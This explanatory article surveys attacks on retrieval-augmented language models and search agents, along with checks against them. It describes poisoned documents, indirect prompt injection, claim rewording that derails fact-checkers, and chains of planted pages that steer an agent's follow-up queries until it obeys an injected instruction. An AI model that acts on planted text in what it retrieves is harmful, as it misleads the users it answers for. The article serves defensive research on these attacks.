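# Checking search queries and source credibility in retrieval-augmented language models under attack

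## How retrieval-augmented systems work and where they can be manipulated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for each question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. A language model alone has only the information in its training text, which stops at some date. Retrieval adds newer or more specialised material, such as web pages, company files or medical papers. However, anyone who can place text where the system will find it gains some influence over the answer, and the person who asked will often never see that text.

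Researchers have therefore proposed checks between the steps. A query check tests a search query the system has generated, either before the system sends it or before it uses the results. A source credibility score rates how much a publisher or document deserves trust, regardless of how well it matches the query. A content filter evaluates a retrieved document by its text or by its relation to the other retrieved documents.

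### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks which air purifier to buy for a small flat in wildfire season. The system interprets the request (fine smoke particles, one or two rooms, probably a limited budget) and turns it into search queries. A retriever, the component that finds documents, returns a ranked list of candidates. The system keeps a few of them, and the language model writes an answer from those, usually with citations. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search-augmented models often answer from the snippets in the results list without opening the pages.

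In the simplest RAG systems the user's question serves as the query, so there is no query writing to go wrong. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, reduce the rest to two formulas, which in slightly simplified form are:

R = the k documents D with the highest σ(E(q), E(D))

y = F(q, R, P)

The encoder E turns the query q and each document D into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The function σ measures how similar two vectors are. The k documents most similar to the query (k is often 5) form the retrieved set R. The language model F produces the answer y from the query, the retrieved set and the developer's instructions P. Neither formula has a term for who published a document or whether it is correct.

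A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. A deep research agent does this over many rounds and writes a long report with citations. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines these agents by their adaptive planning and repeated use of tools. According to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, RAG runs one retrieval round per question, search agents run several, and deep research agents run tens to hundreds. Retrieval also shifts from a curated set of documents to the open web.

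The important addition for security is feedback from retrieved pages to later queries. Another survey, *Deep Research* (2025), describes agents that formulate queries from the evolving context of the task. Suppose the first page about purifiers mentions a particular rating for smoke removal. The agent may well search for that rating next, and then for the models that score highest on it, as a careful human shopper would. Whoever wrote the first page has then influenced two queries that the user never typed. A query check for an agent has to compare such queries with the root question, the one the user asked, but legitimate research also involves moving some distance from that question.

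Luo and colleagues split a deep research agent's work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. They separate retrieval from integration because fetching a bad page and using its claims as evidence are different kinds of failure.

### Who can interfere, and where

Attackers differ in what they can touch, and the differences matter a great deal when reading results.

An attack can enter through the user's own text, either because the user is the attacker or because an honest user passes on someone else's words. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a user copying text from an attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot without noticing that it contains an instruction. A claim pasted in for fact-checking creates a similar opening, since the system builds its queries from the claim's wording.

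Publishing new pages requires the least power of any outside attack, and Luo and colleagues call it the most common assumption in the literature. This attacker controls a website but does not know what users will ask and cannot set search rankings. Editing existing pages, such as forum threads, question-and-answer sites or wikis, partly overcomes these limits because those pages already rank well. It also defeats credibility scores based on the publisher, since the edited page keeps the publisher's reputation. An attacker who can insert entries directly into the search results, through an advertising slot, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool, does not have to compete for rank. High success rates under that last assumption are weak evidence of what an ordinary website owner could do. Luo and colleagues also list attackers who control the search service or the crawler, but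 none of the 34 studies they coded examines such attackers.

Attackers can plant poisoned documents or indirect prompt injections. A poisoned document is written or edited so that the system retrieves it and answers differently; typically it states something false. Indirect prompt injection, named by Greshake and colleagues, hides instructions in retrieved content, and the model may obey them as if the user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to this attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that directs the agent without the authority to do so. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to applications joining the developer's instructions and third-party text in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them.

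A detector that looks for hidden commands will miss a page that merely claims, in ordinary prose, that the wrong purifier is the best one.

### What a poisoned document has to do

Most later work on poisoning starts from two conditions that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out in *PoisonedRAG*. A poisoned document must be similar enough to the question to rank among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when it has the document as context (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues built each document from two parts, one for each condition, and planted five documents per question in collections of millions of texts.

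The attack made PaLM 2, then Google's large model, give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a question set with a knowledge base of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. It succeeded on 99% of target questions from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, two other standard sets. Without an attack, the same system correctly answered 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

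Their comparisons show that a document can meet one condition without meeting the other. On Natural Questions, documents that only repeated the question filled every retrieval slot, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time because they made no false claim. Documents containing only the false claim filled about half the slots, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the system almost always retrieved the documents containing only the false claim and gave the wrong answer every time, so for some questions an attacker needs only an ordinary false statement.

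The headline numbers come from tests in which five planted documents competed for five slots, so the model usually saw almost nothing else. The guarantees in "What can be proved about filtering and combining checks" assume that most of the documents are legitimate, so they don't apply when an attacker controls that much of the context. With LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, Zou and colleagues reported 97% on Natural Questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, reports 58% for the same model and question set with a single planted document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

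Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tested how hard the retrieval condition is to meet. They planted one malicious text for each of 100 questions from each of 11 retrieval benchmarks and counted how often it reached the top five results. Unmodified text never did, but adding a short string, chosen by an automated search to raise the text's similarity to the question, nearly always got it into the top five on most of the benchmarks. Ten tokens (words or word fragments) were usually enough. They compared eight embedding models, the encoders that produce the vectors, on only one benchmark, a set of financial questions. The planted text reached the top five for 90% to 100% of those questions. With commercial embedding models, finding the string cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per target question.

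Obscure questions were easier to poison because the collection held less good material on them. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured coverage by the similarity between the question and the fifth-best unpoisoned document. On MS MARCO, one of the two harder benchmarks, that similarity averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

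These results cover only search by embeddings. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results with another model, and commercial web search may behave differently. The attacker also needs a target question and a fair guess at the embedding model. A string tuned to one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. In tests on a collection of real emails, the planted email surfaced almost every time, even though agents often reworded the user's question before searching.

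However, retrieving the attacker's email did not guarantee that the attack succeeded. When the attacker wanted a GPT-4o agent to give a fixed answer, the system retrieved the email every time, but the agent gave that answer in only 2% of runs, or 16% with a longer added string. The same agent sent phishing links far more often, in 66% and 84% of runs respectively. Even when attackers can easily get an email retrieved, defenders can still work on preventing the agent from following it.

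### Relevance, truth and the finished answer

A document can score well with retrievers that rank by vector similarity without containing any answer, let alone a true one, so a high rank should not be treated as even a mild endorsement. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compares how such retrievers score pairs of documents built for 250 questions. The retrievers favoured short documents, early mentions, repeated names and literal word matches. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, they scored a text that repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews above one that named Ubisoft after some sentences about a Nigerian town. When several of these biases favoured the document without the answer, even the best retrievers chose the one with the answer less than 10% of the time. The documents were artificial and built to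 expose the fault, so the 10% figure does not estimate performance in everyday search.

A better retriever is not necessarily harder to manipulate. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021) compared an older keyword-based retriever with a trained neural one and found the neural one less resistant to fake passages. It suggests that improving a retriever that cannot recognise false information makes it better at finding whatever looks relevant, including fakes.

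The model that reads the retrieved documents may also favor text that resembles the question. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) measured which of several conflicting paragraphs a model's answer agreed with. Similarity to the question was a strong predictor for every model tested except GPT-4, while readability and vocabulary had no predictive value. If that holds for newer models, text written to match a question is more likely both to be retrieved and to influence the answer.

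Most of this process is no longer visible once the answer is written. In the formula above, y can be wrong even when F works perfectly, because R was wrong. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models answering the same medical question, one citing a government health agency and the other a personal wellness blog. The answers may look identical. With no attacker involved, they judged that 27.1% of 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, and that 30.6% distorted the source's content. The models that represented their sources faithfully tended to choose worse ones. A check that compares the answer with the cited page will therefore approve an accurate summary of a bad page. Luo and colleagues point out that long reports make the problem worse, because one corrupted finding can appear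 among dozens of sound citations.

### How studies measure attacks and checks

Suppose testers evaluate a content filter by asking the system the same 100 questions twice, once during an attack and once without one. Separately, they run the filter on 1,000 retrieved documents, 50 of which are poisoned.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met | 30 of 100 | 30% |
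| Clean accuracy | Questions the system answers correctly with no attack | 76 of 100 | 76% |
| Recall of the check | Poisoned documents that the filter flags | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Legitimate documents that the filter flags | 95 of 950 | 10% |
| False rejection rate | Legitimate questions that the system refuses with no attack | 6 of 100 | 6% |

Of the 135 documents this filter flags, 95 are legitimate. If only 5 documents in 1,000 were poisoned, it would catch 4 and flag about 100 legitimate ones. The harm depends on what the system does with flagged documents. If it discards them, each false positive becomes a false rejection, which means that a check has refused a legitimate query, source or answer. If the system only gives flagged documents less weight, a false positive may do little harm.

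When a check produces a score, someone has to choose the cut-off. *ReliableRAG* (2026), for instance, has a language model rate credibility from 0 to 10 and labels anything below a threshold as low. A higher threshold catches more bad documents but also mislabels more good ones, so the paper reports both rates across the whole range of thresholds.

In this literature, recall can also mean the share of planted documents that a retriever under attack returns, in which case higher recall is worse.

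Attack success rate causes the most confusion because studies define success differently. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the output contained the text of the attacker's answer. When they checked the outputs by hand, the figure for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In their RAG tests, Chang and colleagues excluded questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer even without an attack; in their agent tests, success could mean an email sent to every contact. Other attacks aim for any wrong answer. By that standard, the system that answered 70% of its Natural Questions targets correctly would show a 30% success rate before any attack.

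What attackers know and can do varies just as much. Luo and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies are not comparable unless each study reports both. For agents that search repeatedly, they propose measuring an attacker's strength by the number of results it can insert in each round, since a single planted page is often diluted as the agent keeps searching.

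## Experiments with reworded claims that lead to poor search queries

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, tested how much an attacker can do by changing only the wording of a claim submitted for fact-checking. Their attacker plants no documents, cannot change search rankings and sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

The systems under attack are language models that search the web, judge whether a claim is true or false, and write a justification. Errors are easy to count because every test claim has a known verdict.

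### Rewording a claim but keeping its meaning

Ou and colleagues describe three classes of rewording. The first makes a claim harder to search for by, for example, describing a person instead of naming them or surrounding the key words with background. The second makes the claim harder to reason about, with nested clauses or double negatives. The third turns a simple fact into a chain of facts, so the system has to work out what the claim refers to before checking it.

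Ou and colleagues used an automated loop to find rewordings that worked, with up to ten attempts per claim. GPT-4o reworded the claim, a version of the same model with web access fact-checked it, and another instance of GPT-4o assessed how the verdict and justification had changed. The fact-checking model was a stand-in, so the attacker did not need to test rewordings on the real targets. The researchers then ran the finished claims through three other systems, DEFAME, HiSS and LEMMA.

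Each rewording also had to keep the original meaning. During the loop, it had to score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and each version had to follow logically from the other. For the final count, Ou and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions not contradict each other. People checked the claims that passed only this looser test. A claim can become vaguer without contradicting the original, so the results depend partly on the checkers' judgments.

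The test set contained 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, a fact-checking benchmark, after Ou and colleagues removed claims that lacked enough evidence for a verdict. These split almost evenly between true and false, so a system that gave every claim the same verdict would score about 50%.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy after character-level changes | Accuracy after DECEIVE-AFC | Attack success rate of DECEIVE-AFC |
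|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6–73.1% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1–73.4% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2–59.7% | 51.1% | 18.8% |

The character-level changes came from earlier work and included swapped letters, look-alike symbols and phonetic spellings. Their success rates ranged from 4.3% to 12.1%. When digits replaced letters, HiSS returned so many refusals instead of verdicts that Ou and colleagues left that result out. Rewording had a much higher success rate on DEFAME, but on LEMMA the most effective character-level change came within about four percentage points of it.

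Ou and colleagues' loop uses a similarity test to check that each rewording keeps the claim's meaning. When they switched off this check, the stand-in's verdict flipped slightly more often (43.3% of claims instead of 42.1%), but the share of valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1% because many of the flipped claims no longer meant the same thing.

### Did the search fail, or the reasoning?

The accuracy figures don't show whether the attacks succeeded because the search returned other pages or because the model misread the same pages. Ou and colleagues do not report results separately for each class of rewording, or compare the queries and pages retrieved before and after the change. They do compare the justifications, and those from successful attacks shared fewer words with the original ones than those from failed attacks did (0.470 against 0.617 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap).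 Either cause could explain that difference, but so could the change of verdict, since an argument that a claim is false uses different words from an argument that it is true.

The stand-in system judged 90.5% of the original claims correctly, but only 57.4% after the attack. Ou and colleagues attribute the high initial accuracy to the system often finding published fact-checks that contained both the claim and its verdict. A reworded claim may no longer match those articles. If so, failed searches caused part of the drop in accuracy, and better queries might have prevented that part.

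An experiment could separate the two explanations by swapping the evidence. Testers would give the model the reworded claim with the pages retrieved for the original, and then the original claim with the pages retrieved for the rewording. If accuracy dropped only in the second case, the queries would be the cause. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar separation for planted documents by measuring which evidence reaches the model, not what the model does with it.

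Ou and colleagues propose checking the system's interpretation of the claim, its search queries and its evidence at intermediate stages. They also propose training models on pairs of original and reworded claims. They test neither idea, so their study gives a reason to try query checks but doesn't show that the checks work.

The true-or-false scoring would also be a poor test of such checks. A system that detects a failed search should probably return no verdict, and a fair test would have to score that differently from a wrong verdict. The test would also have to count how often a check rejects honest claims that are clumsily worded.

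### What a query check can compare

Someone might reword the claim "The Severn Bridge opened in 1966" as "The older of the two road crossings over the estuary of Britain's longest river admitted its first motorists in 1966." The system would then search for "older road crossing estuary Britain's longest river first motorists 1966". The search might return a list of rivers by length, a history of motoring in the 1960s and a page about tides. A good search engine might well do better, but the query would be faithful to the claim either way.

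**Embedding similarity.** The system can turn the claim and the query into vectors, c and q, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(c, q) = (c · q) / (‖c‖ ‖q‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The check rejects queries whose cosine is below some cut-off.

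The bridge query would probably pass, since nearly all its words come from the claim. The system receives only the reworded claim, so it can't compare the query with the original. Even that comparison might not help, because the rewordings in *DECEIVE-AFC* had to score at least 0.7 against the original. Raising the cut-off would reject more legitimate queries, a problem that query anchoring also has (see "Experiments with retrieved pages that steer the next query").

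An entailment model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system first has to turn a keyword query into a statement. This test can catch mistakes that similarity misses. For example, "the bridge opened in 1966" and "the bridge did not open in 1966" share most of their words but cannot both be true. Requiring the query and the claim to entail each other would be too strict, because a useful sub-question, such as when construction began, covers only part of the matter. The check might therefore only be able to reject contradictions, in which case it would not reject the bridge query, which doesn't contradict anything.

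The system can list the names, dates and numbers in the claim and check that its queries preserve them. This would catch a query that drops 1966 or changes it to 1996. In the example, the query keeps the date, but the claim describes the Severn Bridge without naming it. The check becomes more useful if the system first identifies the bridge and adds its name to the list. This takes at least one more step, and a wrong identification would misdirect every later query.

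The system can also write several queries independently, run them all and compare the results. If "Severn Bridge opening date" returns pages about a bridge and the long description returns pages about tides, the mismatch is a warning. But the queries are hard to make independent because they all start from the same claim. If they all keep its odd wording, they may fail together and appear to agree. LEMMA already writes several queries per claim and still fell to 51.1%, although it uses them to gather evidence, not to check one query against another. The extra searches also take time and cost money, as described in "Measured costs: computation, delay and rejected good material".

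So a query can pass similarity, entailment and name checks and still find nothing useful. A system also needs to test the results. In the bridge example, even a simple check for whether any page gives an opening date for a bridge would help.

### Judging the results and searching again

An early design along these lines is Corrective RAG, which Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built to deal with irrelevant search results. A small trained model, the retrieval evaluator, scores each retrieved document for relevance to the question. The system then chooses among three actions:

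- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved documents and removes irrelevant passages.
- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all, has ChatGPT rewrite the question as keywords and searches the web.
- In between, it combines the passages it kept with results from a new web search.

On PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works, the evaluator judged the quality of retrieval correctly 84.3% of the time, while ChatGPT's best result was 64.7%. Corrective RAG raised answer accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9% with one language model and from 52.8% to 59.8% with another. When Yan and colleagues removed the keyword rewriting, accuracy fell to 51.7% and 56.2%, so the rewriting had improved accuracy for honest users by 3.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

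The experiments did not include an attacker. They simulated a weak retriever by deleting good results at random, which is a much easier problem to handle than documents written to look relevant.

The evaluator may also depend heavily on names. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) closely reproduced the PopQA result (54.4%) and examined which words influenced the evaluator's scores in nine cases. The evaluator gave higher scores mainly to documents that contained the same names as the question. It gave a low score to a correct document for "Who directed Titanic?", apparently because film titles were rare in its training data. On a set of science questions, which had few names to match, it put 88.3% in the uncertain middle category.

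Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matters for reworded claims. If a claim describes the Severn Bridge without naming it, an evaluator that matches names may give a low score to the page that settles the question. The low score would trigger another search, but the new query would come from the same vague claim, and the evaluator would judge the new results in the same way.

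A false document that uses the right name poses the opposite problem. Yalavarthi found a mild version without an attacker. For questions about someone's religion, the evaluator most often approved the retrieved documents, yet only 5% of the system's answers were correct. The documents were probably about the right person but lacked the answer.

Zou and colleagues' poisoning attack succeeded on 70% to 82% of target questions against Corrective RAG, depending on the question set and the version of the attack, compared with 90% to 99% against the ordinary system. The evaluator may not explain the difference, because Corrective RAG changes several components at once. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining success to the relevance of the planted texts to the questions. Scoring relevance therefore gives no basis for rejecting them.

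There is little later evidence. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that its attack works against "advanced RAG frameworks", but the attack requires modifying the retriever, which an ordinary website owner cannot do. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares seven defences on Natural Questions, but not Corrective RAG.

### Rewriting the query to avoid planted documents

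Researchers have more often tested the simpler idea of paraphrasing the question before searching. If an attacker has tuned a document to one wording, a search with different wording might not retrieve it.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question. The success rate of their simpler attack, which needs no access to the retriever, fell by 6 to 12 points, to 87% on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues also tried five paraphrases per question, on 11 benchmarks. The share of cases in which the planted text reached the top five results typically fell by less than 10%. This drop disappeared in an adaptive attack, in which they tuned the text to several paraphrases at once.

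Other attacks have held up similarly:

- In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), paraphrased questions still retrieved the planted document more than 93% of the time. A document tuned to one question often also affected three to five related questions on the same topic.
- *MIRAGE* (2025) tunes each document to a range of questions that users might ask, and reports that paraphrasing is ineffective against it.
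- *Confundo* (2026) found that paraphrasing both the question and the retrieved text gave the strongest protection of three variants, but its attack still outperformed earlier ones under all of them.
- *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) attacked a system that retrieves images with captions. With paraphrased questions, the attack succeeded 48.5% of the time in one configuration.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme retrieval result. The attack splits a false answer between two documents. In the paper's example, one document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the winner of those games also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both may conclude that Argentina won the World Cup, although neither document says so and France was the actual winner. The attacker also adds text that makes the documents look authoritative.

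Zhang and colleagues built the documents from the original questions, then searched with five rewritten versions of each question. Contriever returned both documents 99.9% of the time, averaged over three question sets. The test used no other retriever and did not measure how often the rewritten questions led to false answers.

With the original questions, two planted documents among ten retrieved ones made Gemini 2.0 Flash give the false answer 83% to 90% of the time. The attacker could try up to 25 variations per question against the system. Without this step, the attack succeeded 22% of the time on MS MARCO instead of 83%. A smaller model, Llama-2-7B, was less vulnerable on Natural Questions (46%, compared with 88% for Gemini), perhaps because it often failed to connect the two documents. Answering from each document separately and taking a majority vote reduced the attack's success, but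 it also worsened answers to ordinary questions that need facts from more than one document.

Paraphrasing hardly changed what the retriever found in the poisoning tests, which seems to conflict with *DECEIVE-AFC*, where rewording a claim could ruin a fact-check. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. The poisoning tests used ordinary paraphrases, while Ou and colleagues searched for the rare rewordings that cause failure. The poisoning tests also mostly compared embeddings in a fixed collection, whereas the fact-checkers in *DECEIVE-AFC* wrote their own queries for the open web. The rewordings in *DECEIVE-AFC* may also have done much of their damage by disrupting the model's reasoning, even though the searches were often fine.

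The poisoning results suggest that a check that compares several queries can miss a planted document, because a document that matches the meaning of a question will turn up under every wording of it. Agreement across queries may show that the search is stable, but it doesn't make the documents more trustworthy.

### Asking different questions

A system can also ask different questions about a claim, as a human fact-checker would. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant pages in which friends confirm the letter. A fact-checking agent that asks who first published the story finds that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website, and the planted pages don't contain information about its origin.

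He and colleagues compared two agents that break claims down in this way, DEFAME and InFact, with a simple system that searches for the claim itself. They used claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark that supplies web evidence for each claim. For each system, they kept only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which left between 265 and 274. Planting passages equal to 8% of a claim's evidence meant adding about 66 on average. An attack succeeded if it flipped the verdict from true to false or the reverse.

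| Attack, with planted passages equal to 8% of the evidence | Simple system | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, aimed at the claim | 57.4% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction, aimed at the sub-questions | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Asking sub-questions lowered the success rate of the older attack from Zou and colleagues by 12 to 15 points. Fact2Fiction removed most of that advantage by predicting which sub-questions the agent will ask and planting false answers to each. At a lower poisoning rate of 1%, or about eight passages, it still flipped 42.4% of verdicts on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact.

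These figures call for some caution. Planting little more than the bare claim, or a statement that it was false, flipped 14.6% of InFact's verdicts and 17.8% of DEFAME's at the 1% dose. The models' settings also made their output vary between runs, so a few verdicts may have changed by chance. The attacker could insert passages directly into each claim's evidence collection, without competing for a place in live search results.

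Fact2Fiction also exploits the justifications that fact-checkers publish. The attacker first submits the claim, reads the explanation, and concentrates the planted passages on the sub-questions that mattered most to the verdict. When He and colleagues spread the passages evenly instead, the attack's success rate on InFact at the 1% dose fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Hiding the justifications would make this targeting harder, but it would also make it harder for readers to notice that a search had gone wrong.

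Paraphrasing the claim before checking it lowered the attack's success rate at the 1% dose only to 39.4% on both agents. A content filter that looked for tight clusters of similar passages lowered it further, to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact, but the attack still reversed about a quarter of the verdicts that the agents had originally got right.

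## Experiments with retrieved pages that steer the next query

To attack fact-checking agents, He and colleagues had to predict which sub-questions the agents would ask. An attacker can avoid some of that guesswork by planting a page that prompts the agent to ask a particular question.

Such a page exploits the feedback from retrieved pages to later queries, which in simplified form is:

qₜ₊₁ = G(q₀, R₁, …, Rₜ)

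Here q₀ is the root question, Rₜ is the set of documents retrieved in round t, and G is the language model that writes the next query, qₜ₊₁. An attacker needs one page that ranks well for an early query. If that page leads the agent to write a new query, the attacker's other pages only have to match that query.

Suppose a page about air purifiers mentions a "smoke rebound index", a term invented by the attacker. An agent that searches for the term will find mostly the attacker's pages, because nobody else has written about it. The attacker's page that recommends a purifier may never mention wildfires or small flats, so a search for the root question might not have found it. A question about an invented term is an extreme case of the obscure questions that Chang and colleagues found easier to poison.

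### Changing the research plan

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, attacked gpt-researcher, an open-source deep research agent that runs a first search, writes a list of subtasks and then researches each one. They chose 25 research questions and a false story for each. For every story, they prepared five documents that built the case for it step by step, with later documents presenting earlier claims as established.

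One question was about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, an attempt to produce fusion with sound waves, was taking over. The agent then added a subtask on sonofusion, and searching for that returned more planted documents.

Pan and colleagues simulated the attack. For each subtask, they mixed the planted documents with real web results, ranked them all by keyword match and embedding similarity, and kept only as many as the original search had returned. The planted documents therefore had to displace real ones. When all five were used, they made up 52.3% of what the agent retrieved. Pan and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because the simulation did not include a search engine's spam filters or its preference for established sites.

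They measured the damage with a score called PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the finished report, sorts them by type and judges whether each one matches a claim in the planted documents. The score is:

PRISM = total weight of the infected claims / total weight of all 30 claims

The weights range from 4 for a factual claim to 8 for a claim that frames how the reader should see the topic. In a report with 20 factual and 10 framing claims, three infected factual claims give 12/160, or 7.5%, while three infected framing claims give 24/160, or 15%. Pan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and did not test them on readers. In 94.7% of 300 cases, human annotators agreed with the language model about whether a claim was infected.

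With five planted documents, the score averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions. It was lowest for questions that compared methods (14.2%) and highest for forecasts (35.1%). With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% at every research depth. But material that appeared as interpretation in shallow runs tended to appear as fact in deeper ones, which probably makes it harder for a reader to notice.

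Pan and colleagues then tested whether the damage came from the planted documents or from the subtasks those documents had led to. They took the subtask lists from runs with one and with five planted documents, and combined each list with one or five planted documents in the later searches.

| Subtask list taken from a run with | PRISM, one document planted in later searches | PRISM, five documents planted in later searches |
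|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four more planted documents made no difference with the first list, presumably because few of its subtasks gave them a chance to appear. Changing the list raised the score by 8.7 points even with a single planted document. The results are somewhat noisy, since ordinary runs with five documents averaged 26.4%, against 29.5% for the matching cell here. Still, they are a good reason to check the plan as well as the documents.

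### Leading an agent away from the question

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, led agents much further from the root question. In one example, a user asks whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. A planted page claims that Broughtonia is not a valid name and recommends a search for a famous quote by Vraxxen Plimorio, who does not exist. The agent runs that search, and further planted pages lead it through more searches about Plimorio. The last page, which has nothing to do with orchids, contains an indirect prompt injection that tells the agent to give the attacker's answer.

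Choi and colleagues tested ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with searching, and WebThinker, a similar design for models trained to reason at length. The questions came from three datasets and required facts from several documents. The attacker could see the agent's searches, which some commercial products display, and planted pages to match them. An attack succeeded if the attacker's answer appeared in the final output.

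| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 66% | 54% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% | 57% | 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 53% | 39% |

The poisoning attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases in the same tests. Agents that search repeatedly can often recover from one bad page, because they detect that it conflicts with other evidence and return to the question. But some older attacks still worked on the weaker set-ups. One that combined several kinds of injected instruction succeeded in 46% of cases on MuSiQue with Qwen.

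The attack depended on the sequence of searches as well as the text. When Choi and colleagues merged the whole chain into a single page, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% with Qwen and from 51% to 6% with QwQ. Removing only the last page reduced the success rate to zero, but Qwen's accuracy still dropped from 68% to 24%. An attacker who only wants to cause wrong answers may not need the last page's instruction, so catching that page alone would not protect the user.

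Hiding the agent's searches from the attacker helped somewhat. Attacks on WebThinker then succeeded 23% to 38% of the time, compared with 23% to 57% when the attacker could see the searches.

The defences worked unevenly across models. RAGDefender, a content filter, lowered attack success on HotpotQA to 4% with DeepSeek and 10% with QwQ, but success rose from 39% to 47% with Qwen. The "sandwich" defence, which usually repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, reduced success from 51% to 18% with QwQ but did not reduce it with Llama, where it was 64% without the defence and 66% with it. Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as untrusted, reduced success to 22% with Llama, but only from 23% to 20% with DeepSeek.

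None of these three defences compares the agent's queries with the root question. Such a comparison might well have caught the orchid attack, since a fictional person's famous quote has little to do with orchids.

### Query anchoring as an algorithm

Query anchoring requires each follow-up query to stay close in meaning to the root question. With embeddings, it can work like this:

1. The system turns the root question into a vector, E(q₀), and stores it.
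2. For each follow-up query, it calculates s = cos(E(q₀), E(qₜ)).
3. If s is at or above a threshold τ, it accepts the query and runs the search.
4. If s is below τ, it rejects the query, or asks the model to rewrite it with a clearer link to the root question and tests the new version.

To choose τ, a developer can run the agent without an attacker and score its follow-up queries. Luo and colleagues set τ at the 10th percentile of those scores, so about 90% of ordinary follow-ups passed. Their version rejected queries that scored below τ without trying to rewrite them.

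The purifier question shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent has learned that one promising model contains an ioniser, which charges particles in the air and can produce ozone, a lung irritant. The agent needs to find out how much ozone is acceptable indoors. Meanwhile, a planted page has introduced the smoke rebound index.

For simplicity, this example uses words instead of embeddings. Each query becomes a vector with a 1 for every word it contains, so the cosine is the number of shared words divided by √(words in the root question × words in the query). The root question, reduced to keywords, is "best air purifier small flat wildfire smoke", and the threshold is 0.30.

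| Follow-up query | Shared words | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ioniser ozone indoor air limits | 1 | 1/√(7 × 5) = 0.17 | Rejected |
| air purifier smoke rebound index | 3 | 3/√(7 × 5) = 0.51 | Accepted |
| air purifier ioniser ozone limits small flat (rewritten) | 4 | 4/√(7 × 7) = 0.57 | Accepted |

The check accepts the attacker's query and rejects the ozone query, which could protect the user's health. Rewriting the ozone query lets it pass, but only by adding words from the root question, and adding those words to a manipulated query would let it pass too. The added words might also make the search return more purifier reviews and fewer pages about ozone.

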